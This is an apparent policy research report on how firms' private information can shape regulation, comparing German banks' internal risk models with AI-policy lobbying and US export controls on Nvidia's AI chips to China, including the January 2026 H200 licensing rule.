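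Losses on loans under the new system were at least as high as on the others, which suggests that the first bank did not have the better model. Interest rates were also at least as high, so the banks seem to have known how risky these borrowers were. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

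The underestimates were largest where banks gained the most from them. They were greater for safe borrowers, for whom the formula turns a small cut in the estimate into a large cut in required capital, and for banks that were short of capital. They were also greater under a more advanced version of the system, in which banks estimated more of the inputs themselves. There is no obvious reason for honest mistakes to follow the banks' incentives in this way.

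Banks underestimated default rates most for loans made after the reform. By 2009, estimates for loans from the 12 months after it fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans from the 12 months before. Banks do not appear to have altered old figures. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so an examiner who compared each borrower's figure before and after the switch would have seen nothing suspicious.

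Checking reported risks against outcomes is also slow. Suppose a bank reports a default risk of 0.28 percent for loans whose true risk is 0.38 percent. A supervisor would need to follow more than 10,000 such loans for a year to have a 50 percent chance of distinguishing the understatement from bad luck, and more if defaults cluster. Testing a single chip once would reveal a proportionally equal exaggeration of its speed.

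In the earlier example, a gradual formula weakened the incentive to hide a finding about a chip's speed, but such a formula still leaves an incentive to distort the figures slightly. German banks faced a gradual formula, and their estimates were too low across the whole range of borrowers. A sharp limit concentrates the incentive in the few cases near it, while a gradual formula creates a weaker incentive in every case.

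The main concern about the study is that supervisors and banks did not choose at random which loans moved first. Comparing the same borrower across banks, and loans under both systems within one bank, addresses much of this problem. Behn and colleagues discuss other explanations and say that all of them still imply that the reform weakened banks' ability to absorb losses. They did not weigh that harm against possible benefits, such as increased lending by banks that adopted the models, which lent about 9 percent more than other banks. Only the largest banks adopted the models, because the system was expensive to run. In chip policy too, the companies best able to meet a demanding reporting duty may be those that gain most from supplying the figures.

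### Few firms, secret data and no public comment

These methods work because they cover many cases. Yackee and Yackee studied over 30 rules and Bertrand and colleagues studied thousands of lobbyists, but BIS has issued only a handful of major chip rules, and one company designs most of the chips. Libgober's method, which measures how share prices move when a rule comes out, also needs a similar competitor that did not meet the regulator, and Nvidia has none. Without that comparison, a jump in Nvidia's share price would show that investors liked the rule, but not what any meeting had achieved. These studies can suggest what to look for in chip policy, but evidence about particular decisions has to come from records and case studies.

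Officials also have a harder time cross-checking what they hear when an industry has few firms. German banks often estimated the risk of the same borrower, so comparing their figures could reveal that one bank's was low. BIS cannot make a similar comparison for Nvidia's order book, because no other company can see all of it.

The secrecy of the data makes some chip rules harder to check than the banking rules. Germany's central bank held loan records from all the banks and could see which borrowers eventually defaulted. An exporter that certifies that its sales to China will not delay American customers is comparing those customers' actual delivery dates with the dates they would have had without the sales. Nobody observes the second set of dates, so a mistaken certificate may never be discovered. The closest equivalent to the banks' interest rates would be the delivery dates that Nvidia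 promised its customers before it sought the licence, since it had a commercial reason to get those right.

The parallel with banking is weaker where the reported figure is a plain fact. Counting chips shipped takes less judgement than forecasting defaults, and a firm that miscounts can't easily blame its model. A developer's count of the computation used in training falls somewhere between the two, because it depends on which runs the developer includes.

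Yackee and Yackee's approach cannot work for chip rules, which have no proposed text. A company can shape the first version mainly through early private contact, the kind associated with the larger gains at the Federal Reserve. BIS also has less reason than other agencies to explain why it rejected companies' advice, since it rarely has to defend a rule in court.

The gains may differ in size for chipmakers, though, because they have less legal leverage than banks and can face opponents in the other departments that review BIS's drafts. Estimates from banking would overstate chipmakers' influence when those opponents prevail, and could understate it when the White House wants the sales to go ahead.

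## Comments, lobbying records and interviews on AI policy

Researchers can study how companies try to influence AI policy through the comments companies send to agencies, their reports of lobbying costs, and the accounts that people who dealt with them give to interviewers and journalists. These sources cover AI policy in general better than they cover chip rules, and researchers can learn more from them about how hard companies tried to influence policy than about what they told officials.

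### What commenters cite

If companies sent agencies far more technical evidence than anyone else did, officials might come to depend on it. Tran and colleagues looked for this imbalance by counting the sources that commenters cited. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, and kept 40 dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) on AI from ten agencies. After they dropped very short comments, near-identical comments from mass campaigns, and extra attachments, 2,664 comments remained. Businesses, the largest group, sent 709 of them.

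The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find sentences in the comments that cited a source. In a test on comments they had marked up by hand, the model found 90 percent of the citing sentences, and 82 percent of the sentences it returned did cite a source. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

Long comments cite more than short ones, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of commenter would cite if all comments were equally long. The regression also gave every docket and organisation its own baseline, because a docket on a heavily researched subject, or a company that commented on many dockets, could otherwise have distorted the comparison.

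| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research that was preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 16% | 64% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 16% | 19% (5 of 27) |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 14% | 49% |
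| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | 40% | 39% |

Every other group except individuals cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as much as businesses did. Businesses also relied mostly on informal sources, citing about 17 research articles, 32 government documents and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations rely on law and government documents.

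About half of business comments cited something the company had produced. Comments from governments and universities cited their own work more often, but no difference between groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than other groups did, because an earlier study had found that companies did so in food-industry submissions on public health.

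When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. This is weak evidence that companies send regulators poorer research. The figure comes from only 117 citations, and its margin of error, 55 to 72 percent, is calculated as if the citations were independent, though a few companies may have made most of them. Preprints are also normal in AI, and they made up 42 percent of the research that commenters cited. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but their table shows that universities cite their own more often.

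They conclude that there is little sign that comments alone are a means of information capture. This is a fair reading of what they counted, but citations are a poor measure of private data. If a chipmaker wrote that customers were waiting eighteen months for its chips, that might be the most useful sentence in the docket, but it would have no citation because nobody had published the figure. A university's summary of ten papers would score much better on citations, although officials could have found the papers themselves. A company may therefore cite very little either because its information is private or because it has nothing to say.

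The study would also miss some of the documents most likely to contain company data, because the researchers removed appended reports and agencies commonly let companies submit confidential figures that stay out of the public file. The comparison is per comment, whereas Wagner's account of information capture depends on the total volume an agency receives. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any citation changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

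The results are even less informative about chip rules, because the search terms included AI and AI models but not chips or export controls, and BIS's chip rules take effect before the public can comment on them. Much of what companies tell officials about chips also never reaches a docket. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the chip-tracking requirements in his Chip Security Act were technically feasible, according to a summary by Newsroom America. The industry opposed the bill, though a company can think tracking is feasible and still object to its cost. The theory of cheap talk suggests that a legislator can believe a statement like Nvidia's because it weakens the industry's case. Anyone who knew only of the industry's public opposition would not have learned that its leading company thought tracking could work.

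### What companies report spending

Organisations that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports on how much they spent, on which subjects, and which offices they approached, but the reports do not have to include what their lobbyists said. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026. Its subjects included export controls and bills such as the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. It approached the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council, among others. BIS later credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with directing its November 2026 rule, so Nvidia was already talking to the offices that would shape it. Four of the five lobbyists in the report had worked in Congress or the executive branch.

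The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026), the American chipmakers' trade group, reported spending $450,000 on lobbying in the same quarter. The subjects it listed included eight chip bills and the illegal diversion of chips.

Most of the other figures in the table come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The Meta figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

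| Organisation | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying spending | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | January to March | $0.45 million | $0.45 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | $1.11 million |
| Nvidia | January to March | $1.29 million | $1.29 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | $1.77 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million | about $2.5 million |
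| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million | about $3.3 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |

OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, more than Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, put the three companies' combined spending in the third quarter at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The group seems to use a broader count than Stan, since its totals imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter and Stan's figures allow at most $5.1 million.

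These totals do not show how much a company spent on compute policy, because the reports do not divide spending by subject. The association's $450,000, for example, also covered visas, taxes and chemical regulation. Even an exact figure would measure lobbying effort rather than information. A company could email BIS an estimate of Huawei's chip output at almost no cost, and that estimate might do more to influence a performance limit than a year of meetings on Capitol Hill. Rising spending may also be a sign of weakness, since companies lobby more when lawmakers threaten them. The watchdog group cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, by contrast, an agency may give way so completely that the industry has no reason to lobby.

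Chipmakers' clearest apparent lobbying success concerns the GAIN AI Act, which would have required them to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them in China. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to House and Senate leaders expressing "serious concerns" about the bill. That December, lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill. Nvidia had disclosed almost $5 million in lobbying expenses for the year, according to NOTUS, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the outcome as a win for the company.

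That sequence is consistent with industry influence, but Congress drops many proposals from the defence bill, and some members may have opposed this one for their own reasons. To show that the industry's information made the difference, a researcher would need to know what the leaders believed about delays to American orders and where that belief came from. A month later, in January 2026, the government adopted a licence condition that depends on the same delays.

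### The lobbying effort at the chipmakers' association

*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published by CBS News on 1 December 2026, describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary in 2025 and whose department includes BIS. According to Bowell's CBS News video report, *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*, Teter testified to Congress behind closed doors the day after the article was published.

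The $10.5 million is hard to reconcile with the association's reports. At $450,000 a quarter, the association would need almost six years to spend that much. The total may cover several years or include other organisations' spending. If it is all the association's lobbying spending over six years, a good part of it probably went on subjects unrelated to China.

The account of Teter's calls is more informative than the total, because frequent private contact with senior officials is the kind of contact that Libgober linked to larger gains at the Federal Reserve. Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 does not name Teter as a lobbyist, but this does not imply a breach, since Teter may fall below the 20 percent threshold for registering. CBS News describes the lobbying as overruling national security concerns, but the frequency of the calls does not establish what Teter said or whether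 it decided the matter.

Nvidia's policy on public engagement, which predates the CBS report, states that a seat on a trade association's board does not mean the company agrees with the association's positions. That may well be true of many issues, but the policy does not address whether an Nvidia executive helped direct the lobbying.

An official might count Nvidia and the association as two separate sources for the claim that a control will only help Huawei. If one company's lawyer shaped both statements, the second adds little evidence. The same is true of a nonprofit that only repeats its funder's view.

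### Interviews and news coverage

Some influence leaves no record, so researchers can learn about it only by asking people who work on policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over the problems officials take up and the options they consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, and nine named information management, in which companies control what policymakers learn. The interviews concerned general-purpose AI systems and took place before most of the disputes over selling chips to China under licence.

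These counts show which channels experts have noticed or find plausible, not how often companies use them or whether they change rules. Another set of experts might have given different answers, and Yackee found that groups that fail to get their way are more likely to call a process captured. Interviews probably understate information management in particular, because a congressional aide can notice that a company got a subject onto the agenda but is unlikely to notice a figure the company kept to itself.

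Interviews are more useful for finding mechanisms of influence than for measuring them. If an expert says that a company drafted a definition that an agency later adopted, a researcher who would not otherwise have known about the draft can look for it and compare the two texts.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture from research literature and media reports, then searched for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025. The events were the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common patterns were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy,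 copyright and labour law.

The study shows that journalists often report industry behaviour that critics associate with capture, but its categories are much broader than Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Breaking copyright law, for example, does not in itself influence a regulator. The claim that a rule will slow innovation may be self-serving, but it may also be correct, and coding it as capture prejudges whether it is correct.

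The choice of events also affects the count. Reporters write more about industry pressure when governments are negotiating over AI, and a company's private call to an agency makes the news only if someone leaks it. Only one of the four events, the negotiations over the AI Act, produced binding rules that include a training-compute threshold. A study of articles published around BIS's chip rules would be more relevant to compute policy, but it would still cover only the pressure that reporters found out about.

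### Rules that companies want

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, or none. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues instead that fear of AI invites capture by creating demand for strict rules, which large companies can use against smaller competitors.

The argument borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors. In R Street's version, sincere AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The advocates persuade lawmakers that a danger exists. Lawmakers do not understand the technology, so they ask the developers how to write the rule. The developers, possibly in good faith, then suggest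 definitions and duties that they can afford to meet and newcomers cannot.

R Street points out that the lead in AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80 percent since 2023. This competition gives the leaders a motive to seek protection, but it also makes it harder for them to stay united, because a rule that suits one may hurt another. R Street describes a plausible mechanism and a motive but cites no AI rule that came about this way.

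The argument fits some compute rules better than others. A training-compute threshold spares newcomers the cost of compliance, at least at first, because mostly the largest developers exceed it. A large developer could still gain by proposing which training runs count towards the total, since it knows which definition would leave its next model below the threshold. Nvidia wants looser chip export rules, so it cannot be the bootlegger, the party that profits from a restriction. An AI lab that competes with Chinese developers fits that role better, because limits on chip sales hold back its rivals. Anthropic has publicly argued for tight limits. Its argument may still be right, and officials would need to weigh it as carefully as Nvidia's argument for selling.

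R Street would leave more of AI governance to private bodies such as insurers and standards organisations, which it says understand particular systems better than a single regulator could. But an insurer pricing the risk of a new model needs many of the same facts as an agency, and must get them from the developer. The insurer can refuse cover until the developer provides them, whereas an agency needs legal authority to demand them.

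## Performance limits and licences for AI chips sold to China

In October 2022, the US government first limited which AI chips American companies could sell to China. It tightened the limits in October 2023 and April 2025, then eased them in July 2025 and January 2026. When a decision suited the chipmakers, their information may have changed officials' minds, their access may have let them reach the person deciding when opponents could not, or officials may have already shared their preference. If their information explains the decision, officials' beliefs should have shifted before the policy did. If officials already shared the chipmakers' preference, they should have had their own reasons to act.

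### Chips built to fit under a limit

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. A partial disclosure on 1 September 2022 had already revealed restrictions on high-end chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, so chip designers had about five weeks' warning.

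Nvidia's A100 was just over both limits. In November 2022 the company began offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with slower links. It followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same TPP, more than three times the limit, but less than half the link speed. The figures in the table come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Position under the rules |
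|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Over both 2022 limits |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit; controlled from October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over both 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit; controlled from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits; needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over every limit; licences case by case from January 2026 |

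Anyone could read the specifications, but Nvidia's engineers also knew how little a customer would lose from slower links between chips. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, so the loss was tolerable.

If a company that BIS consulted recommended the link condition knowing that it could design around it, this was information capture. If BIS chose the condition itself, to spare chips it thought useless for large clusters, it underestimated the engineers. No published document shows which happened.

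In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The revised rule controlled chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then built the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was 32 short of the middle limit, and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 limit for slower chips. Its memory, which the rule did not limit, was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters most when a trained model is answering users.

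In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to let China do AI, she would restrict its export the next day. Nvidia still sold the H20 in China for about a year. Officials could read the H20's specifications as easily as the A800's, so they did not wait because they lacked information about the chip. They may have judged the H20 acceptable, or been slow to see that Chinese companies would want chips for running models as much as for training them. Nvidia would have noticed that change in demand early from its orders. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

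Nvidia's informational advantage therefore explains the 2022 round of redesigns best, although Nvidia used it to design chips, and nobody has shown that it also used it to persuade officials. It explains the H20 less well, because officials had most of the relevant facts and did not act on them.

### Huawei's output

Once the H20 needed a licence, the argument turned to what Chinese companies would buy instead. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that "China is right behind us", as ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes the controls, reported. Later that year he said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, disputed this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware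 Net Assessment*.

Huang gave no number of chips, so nobody can prove him wrong. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts this kind of vagueness from someone arguing for a looser rule. ITIF thought that China was probably still a few years behind American chipmakers. Because that estimate weakens ITIF's own case, an official could give it more weight than Huang's remarks.

Outside estimates for 2026 also differ. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, took estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Bloomberg, converted Huawei's chips into H200s of equal TPP, and averaged the results. The average implies that a 910C, Huawei's main product, equals about three quarters of an H200. The last column of the table applies that ratio to the other figures.

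| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Equivalent number of H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | at most 200,000 | at most about 150,000, if all were 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | 300,000 | about 230,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | 700,000 | about 550,000 |
| CNAS's average | 2026 | | 390,000 |

The lower figure for 2026 assumes Huawei will run short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and CNAS warns that output could be much higher if China solves that problem. Estimates also depend on whether they include chips from abroad, which a count of what Chinese factories can produce leaves out. CNAS cites research finding that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. In October 2023 BIS had tried to close this route for some Chinese designers by adding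 13 entities to the Entity List. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foundries then needed a licence to send those designers advanced chips.

In July 2025, a few weeks after Kessler gave the low estimate, the administration said it would license the H20 again. If Nvidia had persuaded officials that Huawei could fill the gap, BIS's estimate should have risen before the decision, but BIS did not publicly raise it. White House advisers may have trusted Nvidia more than BIS, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sale on other grounds, arguing that a lesser chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

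Huang's access to President Trump fits the timing better, since the two had met days before. But the administration was also in trade talks with Beijing and may have offered the H20 as a concession that it would have made without Huang. It also had a financial reason to allow more sales, whatever its security officials thought about Huawei. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 percent of the proceeds, though Nvidia said no regulation yet required this (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million.

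The H200 decision followed a similar course. AsiaOne reports that Trump promised to allow the sales after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, and that Huang lobbied for months before the January rule. The government's cut rose to 25 percent. For both reversals, the evidence supports access and shared preference as explanations, but cannot separate them because Huang was lobbying during the talks with Beijing. There is the least evidence that information drove the decisions, since the January rule contains no estimate of Huawei's output, the main fact in dispute.

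### A forecast of lost market share

The chip industry had supplied estimates of what it would lose from export controls before any chip limit existed. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group produced a study for the Semiconductor Industry Association on restricting trade with China. It forecast that if the restrictions then in force, mainly those on Huawei, stayed in place, American chip companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16 percent of their revenue within three to five years. Under a complete ban on chip sales to China, they would lose 18 points and 37 percent. The firm argued that lower sales would leave less money for research, and that the United States would eventually lose its lead as a result.

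The American share of world chip sales was 48 percent in 2018, by the study's figures, and still about half in 2024, by the association's own count. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, 106 percent more than a year earlier. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

This does not refute the study. The government never imposed the complete ban, and its controls covered only the fastest chips and the equipment to make them. Few forecasters in 2020 expected the boom in AI spending, which would have hidden even a large loss in China. The industry can fairly reply that its revenue would have been even higher without the controls. But the outcome does undermine the argument that American companies would lose their lead if they lost Chinese sales, at least within the period the study covered, because they found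 other customers and their research budgets did not shrink.

*Chips, China, and Choke Points* (Steinfeld, 2025) argues that export controls and domestic subsidies risk devastating the American chip industry. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the newest rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. That is half to two thirds of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

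The 2020 study seems to have failed to persuade the Biden administration, which imposed the controls anyway. It had the strengths that the statistical studies associate with business influence, including a detailed estimate that nobody else could have produced. Officials who put security first could accept its numbers and still decide that the controls were justified.

### Delays to American orders

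Opponents of the H200 sales argued that every chip made for China would be one fewer for an American customer. In September 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had more than enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. It explained that cloud companies were renting out all the chips they had, but that this did not mean Nvidia had run out. Two months later, on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress told investors that the clouds were sold out, which could be true even if Nvidia still had chips to sell.

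CNAS examined Nvidia's suppliers and concluded that no exporter could credibly promise that sales to China would leave American supply unaffected. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's superior Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said that capacity for the most advanced chips was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes about 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold all it could make through 2026. Micron, another memory maker, could meet only half to two thirds of its main customers' demand.

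A company's statements to its investors give officials another way to check whether its sales to China delay other customers' orders. If Nvidia's suppliers are working at full capacity, a chip made for China displaces one for another buyer, and a ban costs Nvidia little because it can sell to that buyer instead. If the suppliers have spare capacity, sales to China delay nobody, and a ban costs Nvidia the whole sale. Nvidia therefore cannot consistently tell officials that Chinese sales cause no delays and tell investors that losing those sales would not matter. It has a strong reason to be careful with investors, who can sue over false statements.

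Kress's remark in November 2026 about the backlog of orders for newer chips suggested that capacity was full but did not prove it. The newest chips use a more advanced TSMC process than the H200, but both need packaging and memory that are in short supply. BIS would have to ask the suppliers as well as Nvidia how much of each the H200 sales used.

Congress had considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on the chips. A customer who never received an offer would have known it and could have complained. Under the January rule, the exporter certifies that its sales to China do not delay American orders, and a customer who waits an extra month cannot tell whether a sale to China was the reason.

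### The January 2026 rule

The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption that BIS would deny licences for H200-class chips with a case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the two thresholds as stand-ins for a chip's ability to train advanced AI. BIS set the thresholds to fit existing chips, after Nvidia had designed chips in 2022 to fit an earlier BIS limit. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 according to AMD's published specifications.

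A company would gain little by designing a new chip to fit under this ceiling, because exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American shipments, so none could be exported. The rule also requires an explanation of any change to a chip's specifications since launch.

A company may export up to half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there, from the chip's launch to the date of its application. The company must report its US shipments itself, so overstating that number by 10 units would allow it to export 5 more.

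A chipmaker can overstate its American sales without lying. If it sells through server makers and distributors, it may count a chip as an American sale because an American company bought it, even if the buyer later ships it to a data centre in Malaysia. Chips that smugglers buy through companies in the United States also raise the legal allowance, unless the exporter finds out and removes them from the count. These chips never appear among recorded exports to China.

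Outsiders can't calculate the limit precisely. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85 percent went to American customers, which gives a limit of 850,000. Adding AMD's chip raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. If the American share were 75 percent, the H200 limit would be 750,000, and if it were 95 percent, 950,000. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats all two million as American sales and puts the limit at about one million. The two H200 estimates differ by 150,000 chips, but Nvidia can look up the actual figure. The rule requires Nvidia to share it with BIS, which helps the regulator, but does not require BIS to publish it.

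BIS states the limit in units of the product in the rule's preamble, but in TPP in the regulation itself. For a single chip, the two give the same answer because every unit has the same TPP. The answers would differ if a company grouped different chips together. Suppose it has sold Americans 1,000 older chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 1,000 newer ones with a TPP of 40,000. Counted separately, it may export 500 of the older chips. If it pooled the TPP of everything it had sold to Americans, it could claim 1,750. The regulation compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which favours the separate count. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, omits that qualification and refers simply to AI commodities.

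The supply condition leaves exporters some leeway. The preamble requires the applicant to certify that exports will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips. The regulation requires the applicant to certify that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would cause such a delay. This is a promise about future conduct, and an exporter that breaks it can say it misjudged its supplies. Both versions take "normal lead times" into account, so a company that quotes American customers twelve months and delivers in twelve has caused no delay, even if it could have delivered in nine without the Chinese order.

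The applicant must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for Americans. Nvidia can't know this from its own records. AMD or Google might otherwise have used the TSMC capacity that goes to Nvidia's chips for China, and only TSMC would know. The exporter therefore has little informational advantage here, and its confident statements deserve little weight.

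The testing clause is the strictest part of the rule on paper. Before any export, a laboratory must confirm the TPP, the memory bandwidth and two other specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do its tests there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the sale beyond its fee. It chooses its own sample from each batch and does not have to test every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose the case-by-case review until they name another.

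The exporter still picks the laboratory, and the rule allows the laboratory to earn a fee from the sale. Field trials with auditors have found that reports become more accurate when the inspected firm no longer chooses and pays the inspector. The threat of disqualification counters the pressure to please the exporter, because an exporter whose laboratory is disqualified must find another before continuing. A larger limitation is that the laboratory checks only the chip's speed, which was already the easiest fact for outsiders to measure, and does not check American shipments or supply.

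CNAS points out that the testing clause may also be meant to let the government collect its 25 percent despite the Constitution's ban on export taxes. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and the rule requires testing in an American laboratory, so the government can charge the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the country.

The rule relies on BIS to check the facts that no laboratory can test. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certificates "using any methods it deems appropriate", which gives it legal freedom to demand order books or call Nvidia's customers. A few large cloud companies buy a large share of Nvidia's chips, so asking each of them how many H200s it received would be an easy way to check the American total. It is less clear whether BIS has enough people to make the calls, because it has lost many licensing staff.

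BIS does not seem to have expected the certificates to take much work. It estimated that the change would add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or roughly 17 minutes per application. Such government estimates are often a formality, but 17 minutes is too short for a serious study of American delivery times. An applicant can also qualify for the favourable review by promising to submit the certificate before shipping, so BIS could approve a sale before seeing the supporting data.

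### The arguments over the rule

The preamble says that the rule is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The rule's conditions are meant to keep China's computing power from overtaking that of the United States. The rule does not explain how selling chips to China would help the United States stay ahead, and the best public explanations come from the company and the commerce secretary. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News. Kress made a narrower claim in August 2025, telling investors that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy, according to another Fortune (2025) story.

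These arguments have some force if China would otherwise buy from Huawei. Each American sale then takes revenue that Huawei could spend on better chips. It also keeps Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software, which makes Huawei's chips harder to sell. But both effects depend on Huawei having more chips to sell. If it is already selling all it can make, as the lower estimates of its output suggest, an H200 adds to China's computing power and takes little from Huawei. A high estimate of Huawei's output therefore strengthens Nvidia's argument, and Huang has a reason to believe it because he wants to sell chips to China.

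CNAS calculated that 890,000 H200s would have about twice the computing power of the AI chips Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026, and nearly as much as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. McGuire estimated that a million H200s would add 2.5 times as much AI computing power as China would install that year with domestic chips alone. That implies Chinese output of about 400,000 H200-equivalents, close to what CNAS's calculation implies. The agreement makes both estimates slightly more credible, though both critics may be relying on the same few analysts.

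McGuire also objects to the precedent the rule sets. If BIS applied the same half-of-American-sales formula to Blackwell chips a year later, it could permit sales of 2.5 million much faster chips. McGuire thinks the rule would block most or all sales if read faithfully, but would address none of the dangers if read loosely. McGuire also says Commerce would find it difficult or impossible to prove that a certificate was knowingly false. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also describes the licence conditions as hard to audit and enforce.

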